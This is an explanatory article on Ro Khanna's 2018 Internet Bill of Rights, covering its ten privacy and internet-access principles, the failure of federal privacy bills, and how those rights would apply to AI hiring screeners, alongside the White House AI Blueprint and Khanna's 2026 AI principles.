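# Ro Khanna's 2018 Internet Bill of Rights and his later proposals for regulating AI

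## What was the Internet Bill of Rights, and why did it not become law?

The Internet Bill of Rights is a list of ten principles that Representative Ro Khanna published in October 2018 as a guide for future legislation. Most of them cover who may collect personal data, who may see, correct or move it, and what companies owe the people it describes. The rest concern access to the internet. Congress never turned the list into law, and as of December 2026 the United States still has no comprehensive federal privacy law.

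Khanna is a Democrat who won California's 17th district, in Silicon Valley, in 2016. He is a lawyer and served in the Commerce Department under President Obama. Apple, Google and Intel were among the companies based in his district when Morgan (2018) profiled him in *Meet Ro Khanna, Silicon Valley's Man in the Middle*.

### From a data scandal to ten principles

In March 2018 news broke that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified at two congressional hearings in early April. Khanna discussed the testimony on CNBC on 11 April. His office posted the interview as *Why we need an 'Internet Bill of Rights'* (2018).

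The hearings left Khanna more worried about Congress than about Facebook. Later that month he told WIRED, in an article that his office reposted as *This Silicon Valley Lawmaker Has A Plan To Regulate Tech* (2018), that several members had in effect asked Zuckerberg to write the rules for them. He said nobody would ask that of a bank or a drug company. He thought congressional staff also knew too little and so relied on the industry for information. His draft at that point gave people the right to know what data companies hold, to limit its use, to consent to its transfer, and to move it elsewhere. "We are so far from legislation," he said, noting that even his fellow Democrats disagreed about what to do with the big internet companies.

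Nancy Pelosi, then House minority leader, asked Khanna in April to draft a set of principles. In his TIME article *Facebook's and Google's Breaches Show It's Time for an Internet Bill of Rights*, Khanna (2018) wrote that she chose him because he represented Silicon Valley. He also wrote that he expanded the principles beyond privacy to include universal access and net neutrality, the rule that internet providers may not block, slow or favor particular content.

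Over the next six months Khanna consulted widely. *Introducing the Internet Bill of Rights* (Swisher, 2018) lists Apple, Google, Facebook, the Center for Democracy and Technology (a Washington think tank), Nicole Wong (a former Obama administration technology official) and Tim Berners-Lee (the inventor of the World Wide Web). The Washington Times (2018), citing Khanna's press release, adds Amazon, Intel and Microsoft. *Silicon Valley's congressman introduced a bold—if still unimaginable—internet bill of rights* (Quartz) counted more than a dozen groups, including the advocacy group Free Press.

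The companies on these lists did not necessarily agree with the result. In May, Khanna was still lobbying Apple's Tim Cook and Google's Sundar Pichai to endorse the rules publicly, according to The Verge's *Recode Decode* (2018). He conceded to WIRED that the rights would "hurt the business model" of companies like Facebook, but he expected most users to opt in once asked, which would limit the damage.

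The full list first appeared on 4 October 2018, at the end of Kara Swisher's opinion column in The New York Times, days after Facebook disclosed a breach affecting tens of millions of accounts. Swisher called it "an admirable list" but doubted that Democrats could pass it, because so many tech companies depended on collecting as much data as they could.

### What Berners-Lee did

Descriptions of Berners-Lee's role vary, mostly among those from Khanna and his office. The press release announcing the list, whose title survives in Bailey's notice of *Rep. Khanna releases 'Internet Bill of Rights' Principles*, used the word "Endorsed". A week later, Khanna wrote in TIME that "we came up with" the principles with the help of consumer groups and Berners-Lee. By 24 October, his office was using "worked with", in *Rep. Khanna applauds Tim Cook's proposal for U.S. privacy laws* (2018). Swisher, who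 had a statement from Berners-Lee, wrote that Berners-Lee "advised" Khanna.

In that statement, sent by email, Berners-Lee wrote that the internet needs "safeguards that ensure fairness, openness and human dignity", and that Khanna's principles aimed both to let people decide more about what happens to them online and to improve the health of the internet economy. He did not claim to have helped draft them, and none of the accounts above credits him with any particular principle. He probably advised Khanna during the writing and then publicly endorsed the result, but the evidence does not show that he co-wrote it.

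### The Obama-era forerunner

Khanna said in his press release, as reported by The Washington Times, that he had based the list on the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, which the Obama administration proposed in 2015. Officials who had worked on that proposal also commented on his.

In early 2022 Julia Angwin, editor of the news site The Markup, raised the resemblance to Obama's framework with Khanna. He credited Obama with "a good start" but said the framework was basically a right to know what was happening to one's data, which "seemed insufficient" after Cambridge Analytica. He said the core of his own list was to restrict what companies could do with the data. That meant opt-in consent, under which a company may collect or share data only after the person has actively agreed, and data minimization, or collecting and using only what a service needs to work. He also took from the legal scholar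 Jack Balkin the idea of a "fiduciary duty", a legal duty on those who hold data to act in the interest of the people it describes.

This contrast is slightly overstated. The 2018 list requires opt-in consent, but its first item is a right to know, its minimization rule covers only internet service, and it contains no fiduciary duty. Khanna was partly describing the views he held by 2022. The Obama proposal also went beyond disclosure. Kerry (2026), in *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round of federal privacy legislation*, an analysis for the Brookings Institution, identifies it as the source of the idea that industry codes of conduct, once approved through a public process, would become legally binding ways to comply with privacy law.

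### A guide, with a deadline

Khanna told The Washington Post the day after publication that he wanted the House to pass a law by July 2019. His office reposted the report as *Silicon Valley congressman unveils an Internet Bill of Rights* (2018). In the same interview, he said he was open to revisions and pointed out that the House Energy and Commerce Committee, to which he did not belong, would have to turn the principles into law. He had a text that a leader had asked for and that others might use.

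Conditions in 2018 seemed to favor a national privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a broad privacy law, had taken effect in May, and California had just passed a strong privacy law, which gave companies a reason to prefer one national rule. John Thune, the Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote that the question was no longer whether to have a national law but "what shape that law should take". Pelosi promised Swisher a push for action if Democrats won back the House in November, and suggested a new agency to oversee the industry. Khanna named Republicans with whom he hoped to work. Yet despite the nine-month deadline, he also told Swisher that this was "a 15-year fight", and the longer forecast proved more accurate.

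Democrats won the House, and Pelosi became Speaker again. In December 2018, while Pichai was testifying before Congress, Khanna urged members to use his principles "as a guide" for legislation (Khanna's office, *Rep. Khanna on next steps for Congress*, 2018). No law had passed by July 2019. That November, two other Silicon Valley Democrats, Anna Eshoo and Zoe Lofgren, introduced the Online Privacy Act, which would have given people rights to see, correct, delete and move their data and set up a federal privacy agency. It never came to a vote. In December 2020, Khanna told an online technology conference that a bill of digital rights would be his "central push" to the incoming Biden administration. The organizer, Web Summit (2020), said he and Berners-Lee were still working to create it. He set out the Internet Bill of Rights again in his 2022 book *Dignity in a Digital Age*, still as a proposal.

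### The bills that came closest

The three comprehensive privacy bills that got furthest in Congress had other origins. Kerry traces the first two to negotiations among the leaders of the House and Senate commerce committees, and the third to a template that most state privacy laws share. Much of the fighting was over preemption and the private right of action, neither of which Khanna's ten principles mention. Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. A private right of action lets individuals sue a company themselves instead of waiting for a government agency to do it.

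| | American Data Privacy and Protection Act (2022) | American Privacy Rights Act (2024) | SECURE Data Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsorship | Bipartisan | Bipartisan | Republican |
| State laws | Partial preemption | Broad preemption | Broad preemption |
| Lawsuits by individuals | Yes, within limits | Yes, within limits | No |
| Limit on data collection | What the product or service needs | What the product or service needs | What is relevant to purposes the company discloses |
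| Ban on discriminatory use of data | Yes | Yes, then dropped | Narrower, and the Federal Trade Commission could not enforce the civil rights part |
| Furthest point reached | Passed full House committee | Passed House subcommittee | House subcommittee hearing |

The 2022 bill came closest to becoming law. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved it on 20 July by 53 votes to 2. Quinlan (2026), in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, writes that it never left committee, but Whittaker (2025), in *The Future of Tech*, agrees with Kerry that it did, with two dissenters. The Senate companion bill stayed in committee. A coalition of 48 advocacy groups asked Pelosi to bring the House bill to the floor. She declined, siding with California leaders who did not want a federal law to override parts of their state's law. Kerry reports that some influential California representatives, whom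 he does not name, were ready to vote for it anyway.

The 2024 bill failed at an earlier stage, before a full committee vote. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who by then chaired the House committee, removed its civil rights provision to satisfy members of her party and lost the support of Democrats and advocacy groups. Senator Ted Cruz opposed letting individuals sue. Before the committee could vote, word came that the Republican leadership would not take up the bill at all.

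House Republicans wrote the SECURE Data Act on their own and introduced it in April 2026. It includes several protections Khanna asked for in 2018. Mayer Brown's *House Republicans Introduce Secure Data Act* (2026) lists rights to access, correct, delete and port personal data. But the bill reverses his second principle by letting companies sell data and target advertising unless the person opts out. Khanna had told Angwin that opt-in consent was necessary though not sufficient, and in his book he named it as the law he would choose if he could have only one.

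Opinion among privacy specialists had meanwhile moved away from relying on consent. Kerry describes widespread criticism since 2018 of pop-up forms that people click through without reading. The 2022 and 2024 bills addressed this criticism by limiting what companies may collect. Khanna had warned in 2018 that constant prompts would wear people out, but his list still put consent near the top.

Members of a House subcommittee split by party over the SECURE Data Act at a hearing on 3 June 2026, StateScoop reported in *House subcommittee splits on SECURE Data Act that preempts state privacy laws* (2026). Supporters argued that small and mid-sized companies cannot keep up with a different law in every state. Opponents replied that the bill would cancel stronger protections, such as Illinois's law on biometric data, and leave many Americans worse off. In September, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the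 privacy association IAPP told Quinlan that the chance of a comprehensive law passing before the end of the year was "vanishingly small".

More than 20 states now have comprehensive privacy laws, and each new one increases the number of legislators who stand to lose from federal preemption. Members of Congress continue to file narrower bills. On 3 December 2026, Representative April McClain Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, introduced one aimed at the Trump administration's handling of Americans' data, which her office announced in *Representative April McClain Delaney Introduces Bill to Strengthen Privacy Protections* (2026).

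### Khanna's explanation, and the record

Khanna gave his own account of the failure on CNN's *State of the Union* (2026) on 30 August. That week, Facebook's parent company, Meta, had agreed to pay nearly $18 billion to settle allegations that it had deliberately targeted children and fueled a mental health crisis. The host, Dana Bash, asked why Democrats had not passed protections for teenagers when they held the majority. Khanna answered that he had come out with an Internet Bill of Rights "calling for these proposals" in 2017, with Berners-Lee. He said it did not pass partly because of "the lobbying efforts of some of big tech and money", and partly because Congress and its leaders did not understand how important these issues were.

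The date is a mistake, since Pelosi made her request in April 2018 and the list came out that October. The list also contains nothing specific to children, so it was less relevant to Bash's question than the answer implied.

Some evidence supports his point about lobbying. Facebook, Amazon, Apple and Google together spent more than $50 million on lobbying in 2017, according to *Democrats' Vision for Silicon Valley Looks a Lot Like Europe* (2018), an article that his office reposted. That sum covers every subject they lobbied on, and it does not show what the lobbying achieved. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group that works on privacy, was more specific at the June 2026 hearing. Fitzgerald, who opposes the SECURE Data Act, testified that technology companies had written a weak privacy bill in Washington state, taken the model to Virginia and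 then to other states after it failed in Washington, and hoped all along to present it to Congress as the consensus. Kerry does not say who wrote the Washington bill, but he confirms that it became the template for 19 state laws, beginning with Virginia's.

If Fitzgerald is right, the companies wanted a mild federal law that would displace stricter state ones, rather than simply to stop federal legislation. This makes their lobbying hard to separate from the dispute over preemption, because preemption is much of what industry hopes to gain from a federal law.

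The charge that Congress didn't understand technology fits 2018 far better than 2022. Members who could not say how Facebook made money were in no position to regulate it. By 2022, a committee had negotiated a detailed bill and approved it almost unanimously. In 2019, Kerry had sorted the disputes by how complex and how contested they were, and he called preemption and private lawsuits "endgame" issues. Existing laws offered plenty of ways to settle them, and what remained was a political choice. More knowledge of technology would not obviously have changed anyone's vote on whether federal law should override California's. Khanna is more convincing if he means that leaders gave the subject too little weight. David Saunders, a privacy lawyer, told Quinlan that Congress ranks privacy below the economy, immigration and national security.

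Neither of Khanna's reasons explains why the 2022 bill failed, when Democrats held the House, the Senate and the presidency. Pelosi, who had commissioned his list, kept the bill from reaching a House vote to protect the privacy laws of California, the state they both represent.

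## What did the ten principles require?

Each of the ten principles completes the sentence "You should have the right", usually in a line or two, and none defines its terms. The table paraphrases the list as The Washington Post printed it on 5 October 2018, in a report that Khanna's office reposted. Six days later, Khanna explained each principle in TIME. Some of his explanations only add examples, but others change what a principle would require.

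| | The right, as published | Who would owe it | What the TIME article changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | To know what personal data companies collect and how they use it | Companies | Asks for plain language |
| 2 | To opt in before anyone collects personal data or shares it with a third party | Any party | Adds that prompts should not be relentless |
| 3 | To obtain, correct or delete personal data, where appropriate and through a fair process | Companies, and third parties with the data | Limits deletion to incorrect data |
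| 4 | To have data kept secure and to hear promptly of a breach | Not stated; in effect, whoever holds the data | Adds examples |
| 5 | To move all personal data from one network to the next | Not stated; in effect, the networks | Includes a person's network of contacts |
| 6 | To use the internet without providers blocking, slowing or unfairly favoring content | Internet providers | Nothing of substance |
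| 7 | To get internet service without unnecessary data collection, unless one opts in | Internet providers | Leaves out the opt-in exception |
| 8 | To have a choice of affordable platforms, services and providers with clear prices | Not stated | Adds figures on broadband |
| 9 | Not to suffer unfair discrimination or exploitation based on personal data | Not stated | Adds two advertising examples |
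| 10 | To have data collectors follow reasonable business practices and be accountable for privacy | Any entity that collects personal data | Turns the duty into cybersecurity practice |

### Control over personal data

The right to know covers what companies do with data as well as what they collect. An experiment on Google's settings page, where people could see the interests Google had inferred about them, shows why that matters. For *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014) sent 500 automated browsers to websites about substance abuse and left another 500 idle. The first group saw ads for a drug rehabilitation center more than 3,300 times, while the idle group never saw one. Yet the settings page listed no interests for any browser in either group. The researchers suspected that the center was advertising to people who had already visited its site.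 Khanna's principle would have required Google to disclose that use of the data too.

"Any party" that collects personal data or passes it on would need opt-in consent. Swisher called this the "anti-Cambridge Analytica rule", and it fits that case because most of the people affected never agreed to the transfer. But the published wording doesn't cover how data is used, so this principle would not stop a company that had permission to collect data from using it for new purposes.

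The right to delete data changed most between the two versions. Khanna had attached the condition about context and fair process, Swisher reported, because of the First Amendment and to keep people from removing information that was merely critical of them. In TIME he went further and offered deletion only for incorrect data. He distinguished this from Europe's "right to be forgotten", and quoted a federal appeals court's remark in Garcia v. Google that American law recognizes no such right. (He dated the case to 2014, but the opinion he quoted is from 2015.)

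Protecting free speech does not obviously require so narrow a rule. Allie Bohm worked for Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that helped Khanna draft the principles. In Government Technology's *Is an ‘Internet Bill of Rights’ the Cure for What Ails Tech?*, Bohm said that deleting one's own photo from Facebook is far less of a problem than making The New York Times take down an article. The published version would probably cover a photo that someone regrets posting, but the TIME version would not, because the photo is not incorrect. Bohm expected any law to need some form of due process for deciding such requests. The principle calls for a "fair process" but does not describe it.

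The list requires "timely" notice of breaches but sets no number of days. Khanna's main example was the credit bureau Equifax, which knew of its breach on 29 July 2017 and told customers 40 days later, on 7 September.

Portability threatened the large social networks more directly. Facebook and Twitter let people download their data but withheld their friends' contact information, according to a press analysis that Khanna's office reposted in October 2018. The analysis compared Khanna's idea to the 1996 law that let Americans keep their phone numbers when they changed carriers. The comparison is imperfect because a list of friends is also data about those friends. Under the opt-in principle, Facebook would need the friends' consent before sending their information to a competitor. Neither the ten principles nor the TIME article settles whether the user's right to move data or the friends'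 right to consent would prevail.

### Access to the internet

Net neutrality is the most precise of the ten because it specifically forbids blocking, slowing, and giving priority to those who pay. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, adopted such rules in 2015 but overturned them under its Trump-era chairman, Ajit Pai. Khanna wanted Congress to put them into law so they would no longer change with each administration.

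The limit on data collection applies only to companies that sell internet access, such as AT&T and Verizon. Khanna wrote that a provider reasonably needs a customer's name and address, but that it was hard to see why it would need their browsing habits "other than to sell your data". Under the published principle, a provider could still collect them if the customer opted in. That choice would be less free for customers who could not switch providers, and Khanna cited FCC figures showing that 30% of Americans had only one choice of broadband provider and 13% had none. The list includes no rule on whether a sole provider could refuse service to people who decline.

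The right to a choice of affordable providers is a response to those figures, but no company can be obliged to supply its customers with a competitor. In practice the right is a goal for government, which could pursue it through competition law or by paying for new networks, and a person could hardly claim it in court against anyone.

### Discrimination, and two experiments behind it

The discrimination principle concerns how companies treat people rather than what companies know about them. In TIME, Khanna compared it to the end of discrimination at the lunch counter. He said ads for high-paying jobs should not go disproportionately to men, and searches for "black names and fraternities" should not be more likely to bring up ads for arrest records. He cited no research, but both examples closely match published experiments.

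Latanya Sweeney of Harvard University documented the arrest ads in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013). She started with 63 first names, nearly all taken from earlier studies of names given mainly to black or mainly to white babies. She then collected 2,184 full names of real people with those first names and searched for each on google.com and reuters.com, where Google supplied the ads. Many of the ads came from Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records, and some included a question about whether the person had been arrested.

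On Reuters, 60% of the company's ads for black-identifying names used the word "arrest", against 48% for white-identifying names. On Google, 92% of the ads for black-identifying names and 80% of those for white-identifying names suggested an arrest. Both differences were statistically significant, although the 80% figure comes from only 66 ads. The ads appeared whether or not the company had an arrest record for anyone of that name. Individual names sometimes broke the pattern. "Dustin", a mostly white name, drew arrest ads 81% of the time on Reuters. The company said it had given Google the same ad text for groups of last names, regardless of first name. If so, the difference arose during ad delivery. Sweeney did not test fraternities, so that part of Khanna's example must come from elsewhere.

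The job ads match a second experiment by Datta and colleagues. In May 2014 they set 500 automated browsers to female and 500 to male on Google's settings page. They had every browser visit the same 100 employment websites, then recorded the ads that appeared on the Times of India's site. Two ads for a coaching service, aimed at executives seeking jobs that paid over $200,000, appeared 1,852 times for the male group and 318 times for the female group.

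When the researchers repeated the test in July, those ads had nearly disappeared, appearing only 48 times and always to male browsers. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' ads overall. The May result is solid evidence about one advertiser's ads at one time, but it does not show that online job ads generally favored men, and the researchers did not claim that it did.

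### Applying the list to the job ads

Under the right to know, a real woman in the position of the browsers set to female would have learned that Google used her sex to choose ads. She would not have learned what men were seeing, so she would have had no reason to suspect that she was missing anything. Requiring consent would hardly have helped, since in the experiment Google got the information from the user's own entry on the settings page. She could have changed or deleted the entry if she had known why it mattered. Portability and the three internet-access rights are not relevant to the case.

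The discrimination principle is clearly meant for such a case, but the result would depend on the word "unfairly", which the list doesn't define. Datta and colleagues used "discrimination" neutrally, for any case in which a person's sex changes the ads they see. They noted that many people would be comfortable with men and women getting different clothing ads. They considered the job ads unjust, but presented this as a personal view that no experiment could prove. They did not claim that anyone had broken a law, and Google's policies allowed different ads for men and women.

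One possible definition comes from employment law. Federal regulators compare how a practice affects different groups, and if the ratio falls below 80%, they may hold an employer responsible even without intent to discriminate. Sweeney applied this test to the arrest ads as an illustration. Black-identifying names received neutral ads at 77% of the rate for white-identifying names on Reuters, and at 40% on Google. The job ads would fail by a much wider margin, since the more common of the two reached 402 of the male browsers and 60 of the female ones, a ratio of about 15%.

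Khanna's use of "disproportionately" suggests that he, too, cared more about results than motives. But a test based only on results would also forbid the clothing ads. A workable law would need to specify what it covers, perhaps jobs, housing and credit, and which justifications it accepts.

It would also need to specify who is responsible. Datta and colleagues could not tell from outside whether Google, the advertiser or some interaction between them had caused the difference. If men clicked on the ads more often, a system built to maximize clicks might have produced the difference on its own. The researchers would have blamed Google alone if it had steered the ads to men by itself. They would have blamed only the advertiser if the advertiser had evaded Google's safeguards by targeting traits that correlate with sex, and both if Google had made such targeting easy.

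The accountability principle does not resolve this, because it covers only entities that collect personal data. That includes Google, but the coaching service may have collected nothing about the people who never saw its ads. In TIME, Khanna narrowed the principle further by saying that data collectors must adopt "cybersecurity best practices". This largely repeats the duty to keep data secure, and a company with perfect security could still show its best job ads mostly to men. He added that companies should be "legally responsible" for failing to follow reasonable practices, which is firmer than the published wording, but neither text specifies an enforcer or a penalty.

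### The revised list of 2022

Khanna's book *Dignity in a Digital Age* kept ten principles but changed some of them. GovFresh lists the new headings in its review, also titled *Dignity in a Digital Age*. The right to delete now extends to "abusive content". Interoperability, the ability of users on different platforms to connect with each other, is added to portability. A fiduciary duty replaces reasonable business practices and accountability.

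Interoperability lets someone who leaves Facebook for another platform keep exchanging messages with the friends who stay, which a copy of their friends list alone does not allow.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes other parts of the revision in The Nation's *A Manifesto for Dignity in a Digital Age*. She donates to Khanna's campaigns and commented on early drafts of the book. She says the right to delete personal data no longer applies only to errors, and the First Amendment limits the right to remove abusive content. On net neutrality, Khanna wanted Congress to let the FCC regulate internet providers as "common carriers", businesses that must serve all customers on equal terms. Nussbaum also calls the Internet Bill of Rights "coauthored" by Khanna and Berners-Lee, which gives Berners-Lee a larger role than he claimed in 2018.

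Khanna's book makes "fair process" more concrete for one kind of content. According to Napsha (2022), in *Dignity in a Digital Age by Ro Khanna*, Khanna proposed requiring platforms to take down a post once a court has ruled that it incites, threatens or solicits violence. Napsha noted that Khanna avoided mentioning Section 230, the law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Any right to have abusive content removed would have to fit with that law or amend it.

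Khanna took the fiduciary duty from the legal scholar Jack Balkin. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Balkin argues that social media companies have bad incentives because digital surveillance largely pays for social media. He proposes fiduciary obligations to counter those incentives and protect users' privacy. He models them on the duties of professionals such as lawyers, who may not exploit a client's secrets for personal gain even though the client shared them willingly.

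### The weakness of consent

Angwin raised the main objection to Khanna's preference for opt-in consent in their 2022 interview. Anyone who has seen a cookie prompt, Angwin said, knows that a website can harass people into opting in. Khanna replied that consent was necessary but not sufficient, and defended it as a good first step against some of the worst abuses.

Other critics would not concede even that. *Consent as a Free Pass* (2019), a law review article, argues that consent rules burden people with decisions they cannot meaningfully make and increase resistance to alternatives. If so, starting with consent could make the later steps harder.

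Khanna recognized this problem in 2018, when he told Swisher that having to click 50 times "kind of defeats the purpose". His remedy was fewer prompts, but each click would then authorize more, so people would know less about what they were accepting. In a WIRED interview that his office reposted, he said he expected most users to opt in, which implies that companies would keep collecting much the same data.

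Data minimization addresses this weakness better than any improvement to the prompts, because it limits what a company may do regardless of what a tired user clicks. But it works only if consent cannot override it, and the 2018 list let internet customers opt out. The 2022 heading still reads "data minimization for internet access", but Khanna described a broader rule to Angwin, one against using data in ways that "aren't necessary for the core function" of a service. That rule would cover Facebook and Google, provided the law did not let them define advertising as their core function.

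A fiduciary duty covers harmful uses of data that a company had good reason to collect, which minimization does not. A dating service needs to know whom its users find attractive, but it should not use that knowledge to manipulate them. The duty would be hard to enforce, because courts or regulators would have to decide what acting in a user's interest means for a company that makes its money from advertising. Critics have faulted Balkin for not showing how the duty would work in practice, and Khanna's list only names it. Minimization is the more dependable fix of the two, but it needed a wider scope than Khanna's list gave it.

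Khanna opposed banning targeted advertising altogether, which would have removed the underlying incentive. When Angwin asked about Anna Eshoo's bill to ban "surveillance advertising", he said a total ban was too broad. He argued that a pizzeria near his home in Fremont should be able to advertise to people nearby, and that small businesses and small newspapers depend on targeted ads. Angwin pointed out that Eshoo's bill allowed targeting by location, and Khanna said he had not studied it in detail but would support it if it struck the right balance. He favored broader regulation and prohibitions where advertisers target people by race, gender or religion. Such rules could stop an advertiser from selecting men for a job ad, but an automated system might still reach the same audience by showing the ad to the people most likely to click on it.

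### Critics on both sides

Supporters of the list worried mostly about its vagueness. Bohm thought it set the right goals but told Government Technology that the details would be the hard part. Bohm also questioned whether Congress should pass it as one bill, since privacy had more support among Republican lawmakers than net neutrality did.

In the same article, Roslyn Layton of the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank, said that trust online depends on users' knowledge, technology, business practices and institutions, and that Khanna's list covered only part of this. She wanted more consumer education. That would do little in the job-ad case, where even a well-informed woman could not have seen the ads that went to men. Layton called an Internet Bill of Rights a concept people can understand, but said Congress should keep in mind that the original Bill of Rights protects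 people from government intrusion. She also warned that too much regulation could discourage innovation.

Robert Atkinson, founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, reviewed Khanna's 2022 book for the New York Journal of Books. He liked Khanna's plans for spreading technology jobs around the country but complained of "a heaping helping of anti-corporate regulation" that he said would hurt innovation, growth and competitiveness. Atkinson was criticizing Khanna's whole program, including his positions on Amazon and Uber drivers, and did not estimate what the ten principles would cost.

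Khanna answered, in other settings, that offering people these choices served the industry's own interest. He had no estimate either. The effect on innovation probably differs by principle. Consent and security rules cost money to follow, which small companies can least afford, while portability would help a new company win users from an established one.

Atkinson rejected Khanna's claim that collecting data for targeted advertising threatens people's dignity, writing that if it does, so do beer commercials during football games. He added that platforms generally do not sell their customers' data and that an advertiser does not know who is looking at an ad. But Khanna's principles apply to collection and discrimination even when no data is sold. A beer commercial also reaches everyone watching the game, whereas the coaching service's ads went mostly to the browsers set to male.

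## Which of the 2018 rights carry over to AI?

Suppose a woman applies for an entry-level office job. The employer uses an AI model to decide who gets a phone interview, and the model rejects her application. The model's developer trained it partly on personal data gathered from the web, possibly including an old résumé of hers. The rest of this section applies the 2018 list, as published, to her case. The analysis is independent and does not describe Khanna's own views.

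### One job application, five rights

Under the right to know, the employer would have to tell her what it collects about applicants and how it uses the information. The developer would have to tell her whether it holds her old résumé, but it may not know. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) examines CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web that researchers use to train AI models. It estimates that at least 136,000 of the images show people's résumés, and it also reports credit card and passport numbers. CommonPool's creators had thought it "highly likely" that the dataset contained sensitive material. No evidence ties CommonPool to a hiring product, but it illustrates what mass collection from the web can pick up. Even a full answer from the developer would not tell her why the model rejected her, because the right covers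 the use of data and not the reasons for a decision.

Opt-in consent would come too late for data that companies already hold. CommonPool draws on copies of the web made between 2014 and 2022. Since 2023 many site owners have changed the files they use to tell automated crawlers to stay away, but this does not affect the older copies, and the files have no legal force. Someone else may also have posted a person's résumé without asking them. And because Khanna's principle does not cover use, a company might not need permission to keep using the data it has.

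Her consent also gives her less control than it seems to. Hong and colleagues distinguish the person whom the training data describes from the person whom the finished model judges, such as a job applicant. If she refused and millions of others agreed, the developer could train nearly the same model on their résumés, and the employer could use it to reject her.

Deletion would have to cover both the dataset and the model. CommonPool is a table of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads their own copy of the images. Users have downloaded CommonPool and its related datasets 2.2 million times, so removing her entry from the original table would leave an unknown number of copies. When someone found their medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier dataset of the same kind, one of its creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

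Removing her data from the trained model is harder still. Training slightly adjusts a very large number of numerical settings in response to each example, so the model has no entry for her that the developer could erase. Retraining it without her résumé would work, but few developers would do that for one person. "Unlearning" methods need less computation, but it is difficult to prove that they leave nothing behind. Hong and colleagues cite experiments that recovered personal information from ChatGPT and almost exact copies of training images from image generators, so a model could retain her data. Under the narrower version of the right in Khanna's TIME article, she could not demand deletion unless the résumé contained errors.

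Portability would let her move her application from one hiring platform to another without retyping it, but it would not affect the rejection. It could even hurt her if "all personal data" includes the model's assessment of her, because the next employer could ask her to provide that assessment.

The right not to suffer unfair discrimination applies to the decision itself, regardless of where the training data came from. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen language models as screeners of job applicants. For each of about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, they created four pairs of fictitious applicants, giving 24,024 pairs per model. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in their names, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively white. The models judged one applicant at a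 time and had to answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, approved applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often. Of the thirteen later models, nine significantly favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant difference. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after a correction for running many tests. Gao and colleagues call this a reversal across generations of models, but they tested only one model from 2023. They also used a single prompt, and *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) reports that the design of such a test can affect the result about as much as demographic bias does.

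The applicant would have great trouble proving her case, because she sees only her own rejection and can't tell whether her name made any difference. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the two people in a pair got different answers only 1,396 times, or in 5.8% of pairs. The applicant with the white name got the better answer in 953 of these, and the one with the Black name in 443. The 80% test from employment law might miss the problem too. The 2.12-point gap in approval rates would pass that test easily if the model approved half of the favored group, and would fail only if it approved fewer than about 11%.

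The experiment also shows that consenting to share one detail can reveal another. The applicants in each pair differed only in name, so the models were reacting to a race that nobody had stated. A real applicant agrees to give her name, and the model can infer her race from it. Removing the obvious clue may not be enough to prevent this. Models trained on CommonPool with faces blurred could still classify people by race and gender well above chance, perhaps because of other details in the pictures or because the blurring software missed too many faces. Hong and colleagues estimate that it missed at least 100 million.

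This right carries over to AI best of the five, but in employment it largely repeats existing law. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers, according to Gao and colleagues. The plaintiffs are suing under existing anti-discrimination statutes.

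### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

On 4 October 2022, exactly four years after Khanna's list appeared, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. It set out five principles for automated systems that affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services, with hiring among its examples.

| Blueprint principle | Closest right in the 2018 list | What the Blueprint adds |
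|---|---|---|
| Safe and effective systems | None | Testing before use and monitoring afterward |
| Protection from algorithmic discrimination | No unfair discrimination based on personal data | Checks for unequal results, before and during use |
| Data privacy | Knowledge, consent, deletion and data minimization | Minimization for every system, not only internet service |
| Notice and explanation | To know what companies collect and how they use it | An explanation of how the system reached its result |
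| Human alternatives, consideration and fallback | None | A person who can reconsider the decision |

The last two principles would help the job applicant most, since she could ask why the model turned her down and have a person review the decision. Some evidence suggests that involving people improves the outcome. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared recruiters searching by hand, AI matching, and a combination of the two on a real recruitment platform. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than those from AI alone, and more deliberation made them fairer. The result comes from one platform, however, and Gao and colleagues note that field experiments have repeatedly found that human employers favor white applicants.

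The Blueprint was a white paper with no legal force. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 built on it and gave federal agencies instructions. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Blueprint is available on the archived Biden White House website.

The Blueprint overlaps with Khanna's list, but no known evidence shows that the White House office drew on his list. A common source could explain the similarity. The Blueprint acknowledges the "fair information practices" that a federal advisory committee proposed in 1973, which include telling people about records kept on them and letting them correct errors. Khanna said he had based his list on the Obama privacy proposal, which followed the same tradition.

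### Seven principles for "democratic AI"

Khanna presented his own principles for AI at Stanford University on 20 February 2026, at a town hall with Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont. In an article for Fox News adapted from the speech, Khanna (2026) listed seven:

1. Keep humans in the loop. Self-driving trucks, for example, should still have human drivers.
2. Make every large company bargain with its workers, so that they share the gains from AI.
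3. End the tax code's preference for machines over workers, and pay every American a yearly data dividend.
4. Create a Future Workforce Administration to put people to work in public service, along with 1,000 trade schools and technology institutes.
5. Make data centers serve the communities that power them.
6. Prevent AI from "weaponizing" public discourse, partly by making platforms open up to one another.
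7. Regulate advanced AI models, with outside verification and a strong federal agency.

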